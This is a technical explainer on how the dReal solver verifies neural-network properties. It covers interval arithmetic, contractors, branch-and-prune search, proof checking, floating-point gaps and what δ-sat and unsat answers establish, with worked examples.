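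- The compiler must not undo the rounding. OCaml's *package interval_base* warns that the OCaml compiler may calculate constants in advance with rounding to nearest, which can invalidate interval results. C++ compilers pose a similar risk, and GCC has an option, -frounding-math, that turns off the optimisations responsible.
- The solver's own code has to be correct, including the SAT solver, the translation of the input file and the contractors, which shrink boxes.

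### Proofs that a separate program can check

Early versions of dReal could reduce this dependence by writing out a proof of an unsat answer. Gao and colleagues turn each step of the search into a proof step. The proof rests on two types of axioms. An interval axiom is the claim that two smaller boxes cover a larger one, and a constraint axiom is the claim that the constraints have no common solution in a particular box. If all the axioms are true, the formula has no solution, whatever heuristics the solver used to find the boxes.

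For the constraints y = x and y = x² with x in [1.5, 2] and y in [1, 2], a search might remove the x interval [1.7, 2], then [1.6, 1.7], then [1.5, 1.6]. A checker has to confirm that these three intervals cover [1.5, 2] and that the constraints fail on each of them. The calculation above, with the result [−3, −0.89], shows that they fail on the first interval.

The checker is a separate program that uses only simple, reliable interval arithmetic. When the arithmetic is too coarse to confirm a constraint axiom, the checker splits the box and calls the solver to produce a more detailed proof for each half, with a smaller δ if necessary. This process may never finish, even if the unsat answer is correct.

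Gao and colleagues tested the method on 916 nonlinear formulas from Flyspeck, a project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. With δ = 0.001 and five minutes per formula, dReal returned unsat for 107 of them, and the checker validated 72 of those proofs. Proof size was part of the difficulty. One formula took 1.7 seconds to solve, but its proof had more than two million lines and took 204 seconds to check. The checker also failed on some proofs with fewer than 20 lines.

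In 2014, *Descriptive Control Theory* called proof production an important feature of dReal and suggested checking control designs in interactive theorem provers. The dReal project page documents a --proof option and a checking script with a time limit. The option list for dReal 4, the current version, has neither, so its users apparently have to trust the solver and the libraries it depends on or find another way to check the result.

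### The real-valued network and the program that runs

Even a fully checked proof is about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, and some hardware uses 16 or 8 bits. Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the solver's calculations, but not for those in the deployed network, which the formula leaves out.

Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.00000286. The second denominator should be about 16.00000286 but rounds up to about 16.00000381, which makes the quotient too small. The order of operations also matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. ONNX, a common file format for networks,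 does not fix that order, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines.

Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which such discrepancies invalidated many safety proofs from real-valued verifiers. Counterexamples were more reliable in their own tests. The researchers translated 208 unsafe cases from a competition for neural network verifiers into C and reproduced a violation in all but two.

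One way to address the gap is to verify the C program itself. Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of 912 small C programs, 450 safe and 462 unsafe, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3% and none on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 bugs that did not exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no incorrect ones. The researchers help to develop ESBMC, though they ran all the tools unmodified. The 2026 version of ESBMC also gave no incorrect verdicts but solved only 114 programs.

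Network size was a serious obstacle. Of 296 programs containing control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Functions like tanh also led to false alarms, because CBMC treats the results of most such calls as arbitrary numbers, sometimes within a plausible range. When the researchers added source code for these functions, CBMC's incorrect verdicts fell from 121 to 25, while its correct verdicts fell only from 371 to 354.

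Using a margin is more practical. Suppose the deployed network's output differs from that of the real-valued network N by at most ε on the whole input box. To prove that the deployed network's output stays below 0.31, it is enough for dReal to return unsat for N(x) ≥ 0.31 − ε. The user has to put ε into the formula because the tolerance δ does not guarantee any margin. dReal may return unsat even when the property holds by less than δ.

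For a network with several tanh layers, we can bound the error one layer at a time. If eₖ is the largest error after layer k, then

eₖ ≤ ‖Aₖ‖·eₖ₋₁ + rₖ,

where ‖Aₖ‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the layer's weight matrix and rₖ bounds the rounding error made within the layer. No further factor is necessary because the slope of tanh is at most 1. The bound can grow quickly when the weights are large.

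For N, the margin is about 0.0097. In 32-bit arithmetic, halving x is exact. If each tanh is wrong by at most two units in the last binary digit, the total error is below 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 30,000 times smaller than the margin. With the 16-bit format BFloat16 and correctly rounded tanh values, the error is at most about 0.005, which is still below the margin. But in an 8-bit format with three fraction bits, the numbers between 1/2 and 1 are 1/16 apart. At x = 1.125, tanh(x) ≈ 0.809 rounds to 0.8125 and tanh(x/2) ≈ 0.510 rounds to 0.5. The deployed network outputs 0.3125 and violates the bound, even though unsat was the correct answer for N.

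## Contractors and the branch-and-prune search

Interval evaluation by itself either rules out a whole box or leaves it unchanged. A contractor can also replace the box with a smaller one that contains the same solutions. dReal alternates between applying contractors and splitting boxes, a method known as branch-and-prune.

### How contractors trim a box

Ibex, the interval library in dReal, treats a contractor as a pure function from boxes to boxes. The contractor's output depends only on the box it receives, so a solver can chain contractors in any order.

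Gao and colleagues give the example x = y² with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. For y in [2, 4], the natural extension of x − y² is [1, 2] − [4, 16] = [−15, −2]. This interval does not contain zero, so a contractor can cut y from [0, 4] to [0, 2] in one step.

The HC4 algorithm, or forward-backward contractor, trims more by solving the constraint for each variable. It works on the expression tree, whose leaves are variables and constants and whose inner nodes are operations. The forward pass runs from the leaves to the root and computes an interval for every node. The backward pass runs from the root to the leaves and inverts each operation. In the example, y starts in [0, 4], so the forward pass gives [0, 16] for y². Since y² equals x, which lies in [1, 2], the backward pass narrows y² to [1, 2] and then takes the square root to narrow y to [1, 1.415].

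HC4 can also narrow a variable's interval when the variable occurs more than once. For N(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) on [0, 2], the forward pass gives [0, 0.964] for tanh(x) and, as before, [−0.762, 0.964] for the difference. The constraint N(x) ≥ 0.31 raises the lower end of the difference to 0.31. In the backward pass, tanh(x) must be at least 0.31, so x ≥ 0.321, and tanh(x/2) must be at most 0.964 − 0.31 = 0.654, so x ≤ 1.565. One pass therefore trims [0, 2] to [0.321, 1.565].

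Another pass gives [0.509, 1.406]. In each pass, the lower end a moves up to the point x where tanh(x) = 0.31 + tanh(a/2), so it would stay in place only if N(a) were 0.31. Because N never reaches 0.31, both ends keep moving until they cross in the twelfth pass, which proves with HC4 alone that N stays below 0.31.

Smaller margins make this process slow. Near the peak of N, each pass moves an end by only about the margin divided by 0.38. With a margin of 0.0001 instead of 0.0097, the ends would need roughly 130 passes to meet, and splitting the box may be better.

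A box-consistent contractor examines one variable at a time. It keeps the smallest interval containing every value a that interval arithmetic cannot rule out when the variable is fixed at a and the others range over their full intervals. When x is fixed at a, both occurrences of x in N have the same value, so the dependency problem disappears. No a gives N(a) ≥ 0.31, so this contractor empties [0, 2] in one application. However, finding the outermost surviving values requires a separate search, and the dependency problem remains for any other variables that occur repeatedly.

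Interval Newton uses the mean value theorem to solve f(x) = 0. If F′(B) contains the derivative on the interval B and a is a point of B, every solution in B lies in

a − f(a)/F′(B).

For y² − 2 = 0 on [1, 2] with a = 1.5, the Newton step gives 1.5 − 0.25/[2, 4] = [1.375, 1.4375]. The next step gives about [1.41406, 1.41442], and the width falls from 1 to 0.0625 to 0.00036. The first result lies inside the starting interval, which proves the equation has exactly one solution there. Newton steps are less useful on large boxes, where F′(B) often contains zero and ordinary division is impossible.

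Contractors that process one constraint at a time can fail to shrink a box that is much larger than the solution set. For example, x + y = 0 and x − y = 0 have only the solution (0, 0), but neither HC4 nor box consistency removes anything from the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], because in each equation every x in [−1, 1] has a matching y in [−1, 1], and vice versa. The multivariable form of interval Newton solves all the equations together. A polytope contractor instead encloses the constraints in linear inequalities and uses linear programming to find the range of each variable.

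dReal's developer documentation lists Ibex's forward-backward and polytope contractors, but none for box consistency or interval Newton. The polytope contractor is optional. Other contractors round the bounds of integer variables or combine several contractors. There is also one for "for all" constraints, and *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (2013) builds contractors from differential equations.

### The search

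The following pseudocode describes the branch-and-prune search when every constraint in a list must hold. It slightly simplifies the algorithm of Gao and colleagues.

```
S ← [starting box]
while S is not empty:
    B ← remove a box from S
    repeat:
        apply the contractor of each constraint to B
    until B stops changing
    if B is not empty:
        if B passes the stopping test:
            return δ-sat and B
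        split B in two along one variable
        add both halves to S
return unsat
```

An unsat answer means that the contractors have emptied every part of the starting box. To guarantee that the search ends, Gao and colleagues assume that each part of a split interval has at least a fixed fraction of the original width, so a solver cannot keep cutting off ever thinner slices.

Contracting until nothing changes can take too long, as the 130 passes suggest. According to its documentation, dReal's version of the inner loop stops when it meets a given termination condition.

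Suppose the search doesn't use HC4, and its only contractor evaluates N on each box and discards the box if the resulting upper bound is below 0.31. Near the peak, this discards only boxes narrower than about 0.025, so the search must keep halving [0, 2] until the boxes there are 1/64 wide.

| Width of the boxes | Examined | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 3 |
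| 1/8 | 10 | 4 |
| 1/16 | 12 | 3 |
| 1/32 | 18 | 12 |
| 1/64 | 12 | 12 |

The search proves the property after examining 67 boxes, while the grid procedure needed more than a million points for δ = 0.01. It uses wide boxes where N is far below the bound and narrow ones only around the peak. With HC4, the search needs only one box.

For larger networks, it also matters which variable is split. dReal's documentation describes a rule that splits the variable with the widest interval among those that still need splitting. *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability* (Huang, Kong and colleagues, 2019) compared several rules within dReal on more than 11,000 benchmarks and found that they performed similarly overall.

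The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Contractors reduce this growth when each neuron has its own variable. Once the solver has narrowed the inputs, HC4 narrows the neurons' intervals layer by layer, so the solver doesn't need to split all of them.

### When the search is δ-complete

Gao and colleagues call a pruning operator well-defined if it meets three conditions for every constraint f = 0 and every box B, where F is the interval extension of f.

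- The result is contained in B.
- If the result is not empty, F of the result contains zero.
- The result contains every solution of f = 0 in B.

In their version, the search stops when every side of a non-empty box is shorter than a width ε. They prove that, for any δ, some ε makes the search δ-complete if and only if the pruning operator is well-defined.

The paper gives an example of what goes wrong without each condition:

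- An operator that may enlarge boxes can return the starting box every time, and the search never ends.
- For f(x) = x² + 1 on [−1, 1], an operator may cut the interval to the single point 1. It loses no solution, since there are none, and the search returns δ-sat. But f(1) = 2, so the answer is wrong for every δ below 2 if the returned point has to satisfy the weakening. If any other point in [−1, 1] may do so, the answer is wrong only for δ below 1, because f(0) = 1.
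- If an operator may lose solutions, it can empty every box, and the search returns unsat for every formula.

These examples show that dropping any one of the conditions would make the theorem false. However, HC4 is a counterexample to the full "only if" claim, that every operator violating a condition makes the search incomplete. For x(1 − x) = 0.3 on [0.36, 0.64], one pass leaves [0.46875, 0.53125]. The interval extension of the product is at most 0.2823 there, which rules out a solution, yet the result is not empty. This violates the condition on F but does no harm, because the search applies HC4 again and the next pass empties the interval.

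The "if" half has a more serious gap. In the proof that δ-sat answers are correct, ε is small enough that each f changes by less than δ within any box narrower than ε. When the search returns such a box, the interval extension F of f contains zero there, and the proof concludes that |f| is below δ throughout the box. That would follow if f had a zero in the box. However, F may contain zero even when f has no zero there, and the continuity of f does not limit how much F overestimates the range of f.

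A crude interval extension gives a counterexample that exploits this gap. Take f(x) = x² + 1 on [−1, 1] again and let F return [−2, 2] for every box. This is a valid interval extension because all values of f lie between 1 and 2. Let the pruning operator leave every box unchanged. It never enlarges a box or loses a solution, and zero is always in [−2, 2], so all three conditions hold. The search splits the interval until a piece is narrower than ε, then returns δ-sat, which is wrong for any δ below 1, however small ε is.

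The proof works if we also require F's intervals to narrow as boxes shrink. We can then choose ε so that F's interval is narrower than δ on every box narrower than ε. Since this interval contains zero and all values of f on the box, |f| is below δ there. Natural extensions of smooth networks have this property. For N, the interval for tanh(x) is no wider than the box and the interval for tanh(x/2) is at most half as wide as the box, so the interval for their difference is at most 1.5 times as wide as the box. For δ = 0.001, ε = 0.0006 is enough.

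Rounding puts a practical limit on how small δ can be. Zufferey (2016), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*, describes dReal's intervals as having double-precision endpoints. Near 0.3, such numbers are about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ apart, and outward rounding can keep F at least that wide on even the smallest boxes. The theorem covers every positive δ, but for a δ of 10⁻²⁰ there may be no suitable ε. People use far larger tolerances in practice.

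*Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) attributes a different condition to the 2012 paper. There must be a constant c such that, whenever a non-empty result is narrower than ε, all its points satisfy the constraint relaxed by cε. This replaces the requirement that F contain zero. It rules out the crude example, because x² + 1 is at least 1 and cε is less than 1 for small ε.

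The constant c must be the same for all boxes, although the wording leaves this open. If c could depend on the box, c = 2/width would readmit the example. With a fixed c, the condition suits functions with bounded slope, such as tanh, but is stricter than necessary for others. For √x = 0, an operator that only evaluates the function keeps the interval [0, w], where √x reaches √w. For small enough w, this exceeds any fixed multiple of w, so the operator violates the condition, even though choosing ε = δ² would still give correct answers.

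### Two stopping tests

The 2012 algorithm stops when the box is narrow enough, using a threshold ε that depends on δ and the functions. The pseudocode of Kong and colleagues tests whether the size of f's value on the box is at most δ, but their explanation below it says that the box must be narrower than δ.

Comparing a box's width directly with δ can give wrong answers. Suppose we multiply both input weights of N by 50, which gives tanh(50x) − tanh(25x), and shorten the input interval to [0, 0.04]. The outputs don't change, so the maximum is still about 0.30028. With δ = 0.001, a search that prunes only by evaluation splits the interval into boxes 0.000625 wide. Six survive, corresponding to the six surviving boxes of width 1/32 in the table. They are narrower than δ, so the search returns δ-sat. This is wrong because even the weakened formula requires an output of at least 0.309.

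Testing the width of the value avoids this error. If F contains zero and is at most δ wide, every point in the box satisfies the weakening, however steep f is. This test also fixes the gap in the proof, because it uses the width of F directly. The worst a poor extension can do now is keep the search from finishing. In the crude example, F is always 4 wide, so the search would continue until there were no floating-point numbers left at which to split.

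dReal 4 uses the value test, according to its developer documentation, which comes from comments in the source code. The function EvaluateBox computes an interval for each constraint and has three possible outcomes:

- If some constraint cannot hold anywhere in the box, the box contains no solution.
- If each constraint either holds everywhere in the box or has a value interval at most δ wide, the answer is δ-sat.
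- Otherwise, the function returns the variables of the constraints whose intervals are too wide, and the solver splits one of these variables.

If a constraint holds throughout the box, dReal therefore doesn't need to split the box further for that constraint, even if its value varies by more than δ. For example, interval evaluation on [1, 1.1] shows that N is at least 0.26. If the constraint is N(x) ≥ 0.2, dReal can accept this box without splitting it, and all its points are exact solutions.

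The choice of contractor can also change the answer. For N(x) ≥ 0.31 with δ = 0.03, a search that prunes only by evaluation returns δ-sat, because N's computed interval is less than 0.03 wide on the surviving boxes of width 1/32. With δ = 0.02, the same search splits those boxes again and returns unsat. HC4, repeated until nothing changes, returns unsat for both values of δ. All these answers are correct because the margin is smaller than either tolerance.

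### Combining the search with a SAT solver

The search handles constraints joined by "and". For formulas with "or", Gao and colleagues combine it with a SAT solver and call the combination DPLL⟨ICP⟩. DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is the classic SAT algorithm, which tries truth values, derives their consequences and backtracks after a contradiction. ICP stands for interval constraint propagation, another name for the branch-and-prune method.

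Take the earlier example of proving that N stays strictly between −0.01 and 0.31. With p for N(x) ≤ −0.01 and q for N(x) ≥ 0.31, the SAT solver receives the formula "p or q". The calculation then proceeds as follows:

1. The SAT solver makes p true, and the interval search receives N(x) ≤ −0.01 on [0, 2]. HC4 trims the interval to [0.020, 0.977], [0.060, 0.476] and [0.140, 0.227], and the fourth pass empties it.
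2. The SAT solver learns that p must be false and makes q true. HC4 empties the interval for N(x) ≥ 0.31 in twelve passes.
3. Now q must be false as well, which contradicts "p or q". The answer is unsat.

If the search had returned δ-sat for either inequality, the solver would have stopped with that answer. The combination of SAT solver and interval search is δ-complete whenever the interval search is, because the SAT solver can try only finitely many sets of constraints. Gao and colleagues first write the formula without negations, so the SAT solver only has to pass the constraints it has made true to the interval search.

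Knowing which constraints emptied a box can help the solver rule out other cases. Suppose the formula also contains a choice between two constraints on an unrelated variable z. If the network's equations and N(x) ≥ 0.31 already contradict each other, the solver can exclude that combination for both choices at once. dReal records the constraints its contractors used and generates an explanation from them.

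In their work on proofs, Gao and colleagues note that the interval search resembles SAT solving. Splitting a box is like guessing a truth value, and contracting it is like deriving the consequences. Some solvers use this similarity to connect the interval search more closely with the SAT solver. In the SMT solver SMT-RAT, the *ICPModule* tries to pass its splitting decisions to the SAT solver, while iSAT merges the two searches.

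For smooth networks, the SAT solver usually has few cases to choose between. The network's equations must all hold together, so "or" normally appears only in the property, for instance when any of several wrong labels would count as a violation. Most of the computation for a tanh network is therefore contraction and splitting. In a ReLU network, by contrast, every neuron adds a choice between two linear pieces.

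### dReal as a program

dReal 4 is open-source software under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has a command-line program and interfaces for C++ and Python. Besides Ibex, it uses CLP for linear programming and NLopt for local optimisation, which helps with "for all" constraints. The older dReal project page also credits the SAT solver PicoSAT and CAPD, a library for differential equations.

The program reads SMT-LIB 2, the common text format for SMT solvers, and a format of its own with the file extension .dr. In SMT-LIB 2, the example is

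```
(set-logic QF_NRA)
(declare-fun x () Real)
(assert (<= 0 x))
(assert (<= x 2))
(assert (>= (- (tanh x) (tanh (/ x 2))) 0.31))
(check-sat)
```

QF_NRA stands for quantifier-free nonlinear real arithmetic. dReal can apply simple bounds such as x ≤ 2 directly to the starting box, which keeps them exact while the tolerance relaxes the other constraints. Some decimals, such as 0.31, have no exact binary representation. The developer documentation describes a function that reads such a number twice, rounding down and then up, to get an interval around it. According to the documentation, some old versions of the GNU C Library and Visual C++ ignore the rounding mode in this conversion.

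The default δ is 0.001, and the option --precision changes it. The option --model prints the box found with a δ-sat answer, and --jobs runs the search on several processor cores. dReal's README gives the example sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with all variables in [0, 10] and δ = 0.001. The solver returns a box with x ≈ 1.2474, y ≈ 8.9294 and z ≈ 0.0684, whose edges are between 0.0003 and 0.0007 long. The difference between the two sides of the equation varies by about 0.0009 over this box, so the result passes the value test.

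The README gives instructions for installing dReal 4.21.06.2. The Python package has the same version number, which appears to stand for June 2021. The README also covers Ubuntu 22.04 and macOS 13, both released in 2022, while the Python package's description lists only older systems. The developers therefore seem to have updated the installation scripts after the release without publishing a new version. They also offer a Docker image based on Ubuntu 18.04, which lets users run dReal without installing its libraries themselves.

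## What an unsat answer and a delta-sat answer each establish

An unsat answer proves that the original formula has no solution, whatever the value of δ, so an unsat answer obtained with δ = 0.5 is as conclusive as one obtained with δ = 0.000001. The point returned with a δ-sat answer may satisfy the original formula or only nearly satisfy it. If the formula describes violations of a safety property, a point that only nearly satisfies it is a spurious counterexample, since the network behaves correctly there.

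The older dReal project page describes the δ-sat result as a set of solutions that all satisfy a perturbed form of the formula. That set is a box, which can contain both true and spurious counterexamples. In the worked example, N(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) on [0, 2], and the query is N(x) ≥ 0.30, whose true solutions start at x ≈ 1.0247. With δ = 0.001, the search could stop at the box [1.0242, 1.0252], where the points in the right half are true counterexamples and those in the left half are spurious.

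The importance of a spurious counterexample depends on how it is used. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) discusses a method that trains a network to be a Lyapunov function and adds dReal's counterexamples to the training data. In this method, a spurious counterexample only adds a training point, and the final certificate is still correct because training stops only when dReal returns unsat. But an engineer who is about to reject a controller because of a single counterexample needs to know whether the violation is real.

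The asymmetry also affects how to ask a question. An unsat answer can prove that N stays below 0.31, but a δ-sat answer to whether N reaches 0.30 somewhere shows by itself only that N reaches 0.30 − δ.

### What δ forces and what it permits

Gao and colleagues arrange the variants of a formula φ in a chain of implications. For two tolerances δ′ ≤ δ, it runs

δ-strengthening ⇒ δ′-strengthening ⇒ φ ⇒ δ′-weakening ⇒ δ-weakening.

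If the δ-weakening of a formula has no solution, neither does the original formula or any weakening with a smaller δ. Lowering δ therefore keeps every case in which unsat is the only correct answer and may add new ones. Raising δ can reduce the number of cases in which unsat is guaranteed, but an unsat answer still proves that the original formula has no solution.

For N(x) ≥ 0.31, a δ-complete solver must return unsat when δ is below about 0.0097, the margin by which N falls short of 0.31. It must therefore return unsat with δ = 0.001, but it may return either unsat or δ-sat with δ = 0.01, because N just reaches the relaxed threshold of 0.300.

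The definition may permit an answer that the search does not return. The search contracts a box before it applies the stopping test, and it uses δ only in that test. A search that repeats HC4 until nothing changes therefore returns unsat here even for δ = 0.5.

However, only a δ below the margin guarantees an unsat answer, and the margin is usually unknown before the proof.

### Near misses can be far from any violation

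δ relaxes the constraints, and how far the input can move as a result depends on the slope of the function. A δ-sat answer with δ = 0.001 therefore does not guarantee a true violation within 0.001 of the returned point.

For the query N(x) ≥ 0.30, the true violations run from about x = 1.025 to 1.099. With δ = 0.001, the weakened query accepts every x with N(x) ≥ 0.299, from about 0.984 to 1.142. Because N is nearly flat around its peak, a returned point can be 0.043 away from the nearest violation, or 43 times δ.

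The distance can be much larger where the neurons saturate. For large x, N(x) is close to 2e^(−x). Suppose the property is N(x) > 0.0001 on [1, 12]. It fails from x ≈ 9.90 onwards, but with δ = 0.001 the solver may return any point from x ≈ 7.51 onwards. The point x ≈ 7.51 is about 2.4 away from the nearest violation, or about 2,400 times δ. If the interval ended at 9, the property would be true, but the solver could still return that point.

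Steep functions have the opposite effect. In the rescaled network tanh(50x) − tanh(25x), distances around the peak shrink by a factor of 50, so with the bound 0.30 a near miss is less than 0.0009 from a violation. In general, if the function rises with a slope of at least m all the way from the returned point to the threshold, a violation lies within δ/m of that point.

### Scaling a constraint changes its tolerance

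The constraints N(x) ≥ 0.31 and 10·N(x) ≥ 3.1 have the same solutions, but relaxing them by δ weakens them by different amounts. The second becomes 10·N(x) ≥ 3.1 − δ, or N(x) ≥ 0.31 − δ/10. With δ = 0.01, either answer is correct for the original constraint, but only unsat is correct for the multiplied one. Dividing the original by 10 instead gives N(x)/10 ≥ 0.031. Even the default δ = 0.001 then lowers the threshold for N to 0.30, so δ-sat becomes a correct answer.

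Physical units have the same effect. A tolerance of 0.001 radians is about 0.057 degrees, which is 57 times the tolerance that 0.001 gives when the angle is in degrees. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing δ according to the errors the system should tolerate. If a formula mixes angles, speeds and voltages, a single δ can match those errors only if the user first scales the constraints. The user can multiply a constraint by δ/τ to relax it by at most τ in its own units.

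Multiplying a constraint by 10 takes no less computation than lowering δ by a factor of 10. The value intervals become ten times as wide, so a box has to be about ten times narrower to pass the stopping test.

The factor can also vary within a single constraint. A tanh neuron with input z and output h can be written without division as (e^z + e^(−z))·h = e^z − e^(−z). The two sides of this equation differ by (e^z + e^(−z))·(h − tanh(z)). Relaxing the equation by δ therefore lets h differ from tanh(z) by up to δ/(e^z + e^(−z)), which is δ/2 at z = 0 and about δ/148 at z = 5. Relaxing h = tanh(z) by δ would instead allow a difference of up to δ for every z.

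### Named neurons accumulate slack

The weakening relaxes each constraint separately, so a formula with more equations has more places to deviate from the network. The query N(x) ≥ 0.31 has one constraint. With δ = 0.0035, its relaxed threshold is 0.3065 and the answer must be unsat. Now name the two neurons:

h₁ = tanh(x) and h₂ = tanh(x/2) and h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.31.

In the weakening, h₁ may be up to 0.0035 too large, h₂ up to 0.0035 too small, and their difference up to another 0.0035 short of the bound. The total slack of 0.0105 exceeds the margin of 0.0097, so δ-sat is also a correct answer. For example, x = 1.061, h₁ = 0.7895 and h₂ = 0.4823 satisfy all three relaxed constraints. Here h₁ − h₂ is 0.3072, while the real network's output at this x is 0.3003.

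δ-complete procedures differ in which constraints they relax. *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* keeps linear constraints exact and relaxes only the nonlinear ones. Under this definition, h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.31 has no slack, so the total slack is 0.007 and the answer must again be unsat.

The following table compares different ways of writing the query. The last column gives the approximate tolerance from which δ-sat becomes a correct answer.

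| Form of the query | Total slack near the peak | δ-sat permitted from |
|---|---|---|
| N(x) ≥ 0.31 | δ | 0.0097 |
| 10·N(x) ≥ 3.1 | δ/10 | 0.097 |
| N(x)/10 ≥ 0.031 | 10δ | 0.00097 |
| Neurons named | 3δ | 0.0032 |
| Neurons named, linear constraints exact | 2δ | 0.0049 |
| Neurons named, equations without division | 1.75δ | 0.0056 |
| Neurons and output named | 4δ | 0.0024 |

All seven queries have the same answer in exact arithmetic, and an unsat answer to any of them proves the same property.

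For a deeper network, we can bound the accumulated slack one layer at a time. Suppose the formula has a variable for each neuron's output, so layer k contributes the equations hₖ = f(Aₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with h₀ = x. Let dₖ be the largest difference between any entry of hₖ in a solution of the weakening and the network's true value for the same input x. As in the bound on rounding errors, ‖Aₖ‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of Aₖ. Let s be the largest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid.

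Errors of up to dₖ₋₁ in the previous layer change each weighted sum by at most ‖Aₖ‖·dₖ₋₁. The activation multiplies this change by at most s, and the relaxed equation adds δ. Therefore

dₖ ≤ s‖Aₖ‖·dₖ₋₁ + δ, with d₀ = 0.

Writing rₖ for s‖Aₖ‖ and applying the inequality L times gives

d_L ≤ δ·(1 + r_L + r_L·r_(L−1) + … + r_L·r_(L−1)⋯r₂).

If the output is a weighted sum of the last layer with weights a₁, …, aₙ, and the query requires it to be at least c, every solution of the weakening has an input x whose true output is at least c − S, where

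S = (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)·d_L + δ.

N has one layer and output weights of 1 and −1, so S = 2δ + δ = 3δ, as before. If the formula also has variables for the weighted sums, each neuron has two relaxed equations, and the last term in the recurrence becomes (1 + s)δ. An equation that defines a variable for the final output adds another δ to S.

If a network has three hidden tanh layers, and ‖A₂‖, ‖A₃‖ and the sum of the absolute output weights are all 5, then d₁ ≤ δ, d₂ ≤ 6δ and d₃ ≤ 31δ, so S = 156δ. With the default δ = 0.001, S is 0.156, which could easily exceed the margin of the property. To be certain of an unsat answer with a margin of 0.01, the user would need a δ below about 0.000064. With sigmoid neurons and the same weights, S is only about 20δ. If every rₖ is at most some r < 1, d_L stays below δ/(1 − r) however many layers the network has.

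This is a worst-case bound, reached only if all the equations deviate in the most harmful direction at once while the neurons have their steepest slope. The true slack is often much smaller. A tanh neuron has slope 1 only at zero, and its slope is below 0.071 when its input is above 2 or below −2. Users who know the range of each neuron's input can replace s with the largest slope on that range.

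Slack in the definition, like δ itself, does not necessarily affect the result. For the named version of N, HC4 makes the same deductions from the three constraints as it made from the single one, and repeating it until nothing changes still gives unsat.

### Evaluating the returned point

The simplest check is to take an input from the returned box and run the network on it with outward rounding. At a single point, each interval is only as wide as the rounding errors, so the result nearly always shows whether that input satisfies the query. For the query N(x) ≥ 0.30, the check confirms that x = 1.061 is a solution, with N ≈ 0.3003, and that x = 1 is not, with N ≈ 0.2995.

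The check should take only the input from the solver's answer and recompute the neuron values. The returned neuron values can almost never be exact, because the solver's numbers are all rational and tanh(x) is irrational for every rational x except zero. A check that rejected answers because h₁ differs slightly from tanh(x) would reject almost every true counterexample.

Rejecting the point x = 1 doesn't prove the property. In this example, the property is false, and a violation starts only 0.025 further on. Local optimisation can sometimes find such a violation, and Kong and colleagues use it to move counterexamples further into the violation. Here, one Newton step towards the point where the slope of N is zero moves x from 1 to about 1.058, where N is about 0.3003, a real violation. If local optimisation finds no violation, the property remains undecided, because there may be one elsewhere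 in the input box.

Evaluation also cannot confirm an equation that restricts the inputs themselves. If the query requires x₁² + x₂² = 1, for example, rounding usually turns the left side into a small interval around 1, so the point may or may not lie on the circle. An interval Newton test can sometimes prove that an exact solution exists nearby, but it needs as many equations as unknowns, so the user may first have to fix some variables.

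The ksmt calculus has a separate final answer, sat, for points that satisfy the original formula, but the algorithm in its δ-completeness proof doesn't use that answer and returns δ-sat whenever it accepts a point. With that algorithm, as with dReal, the user has to check whether the original formula holds.

### Lowering δ and running the solver again

Gao and colleagues recommend reducing δ for theorem proving, where satisfying only the relaxed formula has no practical meaning. The user runs the solver on the negated statement and, after each δ-sat answer, tries again with a smaller δ. An unsat answer at any stage proves the statement.

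This process succeeds whenever the property is true with a positive margin, because S eventually falls below that margin. On a closed box, every true property of the form "N stays strictly below c" has such a margin, because N is continuous and therefore attains its maximum in the box, and that maximum is less than c. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) calls a formula robust if small enough perturbations don't change its truth value, as is the case here.

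A property stated with "at most" instead of "below" can hold with no margin. The maximum of N is M = √((5√5 − 11)/2), so N(x) ≤ M holds on the whole interval. Its negation, N(x) > M, has no solution, but the weakened negation has one for every positive δ. Unsat would be correct, but an interval search will not return it, because the computed upper bound on any box containing the peak is at least M, and rounding normally pushes it slightly higher. Every run therefore returns δ-sat, and rerunning with a smaller δ never settles the question. The same problem arises for Lyapunov conditions at an equilibrium.

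When the property has a margin, the solver discards all the boxes before δ matters, and the size of the margin determines how many boxes it examines. For example, the evaluation-only search for N(x) ≥ 0.31 examines the same 67 boxes with δ = 0.000001 as with δ = 0.02. When the property is false or has no margin, the search has to continue until a box is narrow enough to pass the test, so a smaller δ requires more splitting.

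Lowering δ also never guarantees a true counterexample. For the constraint N(x) ≥ 0.30 and δ = 0.000001, the solver might return a point where N is 0.2999995. A long series of δ-sat answers can therefore occur whether the property is false, true with a tiny margin, or true with no margin.

### Strengthening the query

To make every δ-sat answer a true counterexample, the user can ask for a deeper violation than the property requires. If the original query is N(x) ≥ c, the strengthened query is N(x) ≥ c + ε, with ε larger than δ. Any point that the solver returns satisfies

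N(x) ≥ c + ε − δ > c,

so it violates the property. Kong and colleagues introduced this step to keep spurious counterexamples out of their search for solutions to exists-forall formulas, and it works equally well for a single query.

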